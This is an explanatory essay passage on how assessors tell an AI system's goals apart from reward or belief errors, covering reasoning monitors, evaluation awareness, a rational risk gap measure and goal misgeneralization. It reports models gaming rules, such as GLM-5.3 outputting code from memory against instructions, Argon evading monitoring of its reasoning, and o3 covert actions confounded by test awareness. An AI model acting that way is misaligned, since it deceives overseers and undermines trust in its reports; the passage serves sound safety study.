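A model's written reasoning seems to give a more direct view of its goals. *Gemini 4 Argon*, an outside review of Google's safety report on the model of that name, notes that Argon's reasoning is readable by default. Argon can often evade monitoring of that reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. An assessor therefore has more reason to trust the written reasoning when the model has done a hard task well.

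Another approach is to give a model a rule and see whether it obeys. The security company Irregular did this with GLM-5.3, a language model from Zhipu AI. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), testers told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, meaning that the model got the expected result by breaking a rule that mattered. The test shows that the rule didn't reliably control the model, but it can't establish that reward was the cause, because Irregular tested a finished model and did not compare it with one trained on a different reward.

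Tests of this kind are also harder to interpret when the model can tell it is being tested. In 2025, extra training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of cases, but *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) warned that growing awareness of evaluations may confound such results. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, this awareness is much higher in Argon than before, and its effect is unclear. The review quotes Argon's reasoning when it concluded that it must not tamper with a compiler: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason might matter less to Argon if it thought nobody would find out.

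### Measuring the gap between training and deployment

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on what a model writes. They call an action perfectly rational if it has the highest true action value in the environment where the agent is deployed. Any other action has a loss of

Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a)

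where a° is the rational action and a is the one the agent took. Adding up the expected losses over an episode in deployment gives one total, and averaging the corresponding losses over the training episodes gives another. The difference between them is the rational risk gap.

The gap can be divided into a part caused by differences between the two environments and a part caused by learning from limited experience, and each part has a proven upper limit. In small experiments with a deep Q-network on a taxi game and the cliff-walking task, changing the environment widened the gap. Training on varied environments and standard techniques for keeping a network's estimates simple both narrowed it.

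The measure can't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief, as the factory machine shows. An operator who learned to repair a Worn machine has no loss in training. Suppose the deployed machine wears out with probability 0.4 per run instead of 0.2. Leaving it Worn is worth 40 and repairing it is worth about 37.7, so each repair now loses about 2.3. The operator still wants earnings, and the loss comes only from an outdated estimate of wear.

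A small gap can also be misleading. A policy that performs equally badly in training and deployment has no gap. The medical model could also have had a small gap, because the measure takes the reward as given and long lists would have scored well in both training and deployment. Qian and colleagues deliberately judge single actions by their results, not by the agent's beliefs, and they acknowledge that the true values in deployment are usually unknown.

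### Telling a bad reward from a different goal

If a system behaves badly in a new situation, an assessor can start by calculating how much training reward that behavior would have earned. Langosco and colleagues point out that the behavior still scores highly if the reward was badly specified, but poorly if the system learned a different goal.

| Behaviour in the new situation | Training reward | Likely fault |
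|---|---|---|
| Competent but unwanted | High | The reward was badly stated |
| Competent but unwanted | Low | The policy learned another goal |
| Incoherent | Low | The policy's skills did not carry over |

The medical model belongs in the first row, and the agent that followed its partner from penalty to penalty belongs in the second. When Shah and colleagues turned that agent's view upside down, it simply got stuck, which puts it in the third row.

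It can be hard to tell whether a system is behaving competently. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid: that it was heading for some square, or that it was following a rule without a goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent that went to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for an agent whose skills had failed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

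The reward for a new situation may also be unavailable. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The reward was badly stated if the people who rated answers in training would have approved of this one; otherwise, the model had learned to be informative in cases where it should have refused. Shah and colleagues could not tell which, because OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, and one of the developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers. A developer who keeps the scoring rules and can apply them to new answers can avoid this uncertainty.

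The assessor can find out which other goal a policy has learned by separating features that always occurred together in training, as the permeable wall separated "move right" from "go to the wall". The assessor has to do this one feature at a time and can test only the features they think of.

A system could earn a high reward by habit or by aiming at the score. To find out which, the assessor could tell the medical model, without retraining it, that the graders now penalise long lists. A model acting from habit would keep writing long lists until further training changed it, while a model aiming at the score would shorten its answers at once. A model that was only following instructions would also shorten them, so the assessor would also need cases in which the user asks for one thing and the graders reward another.
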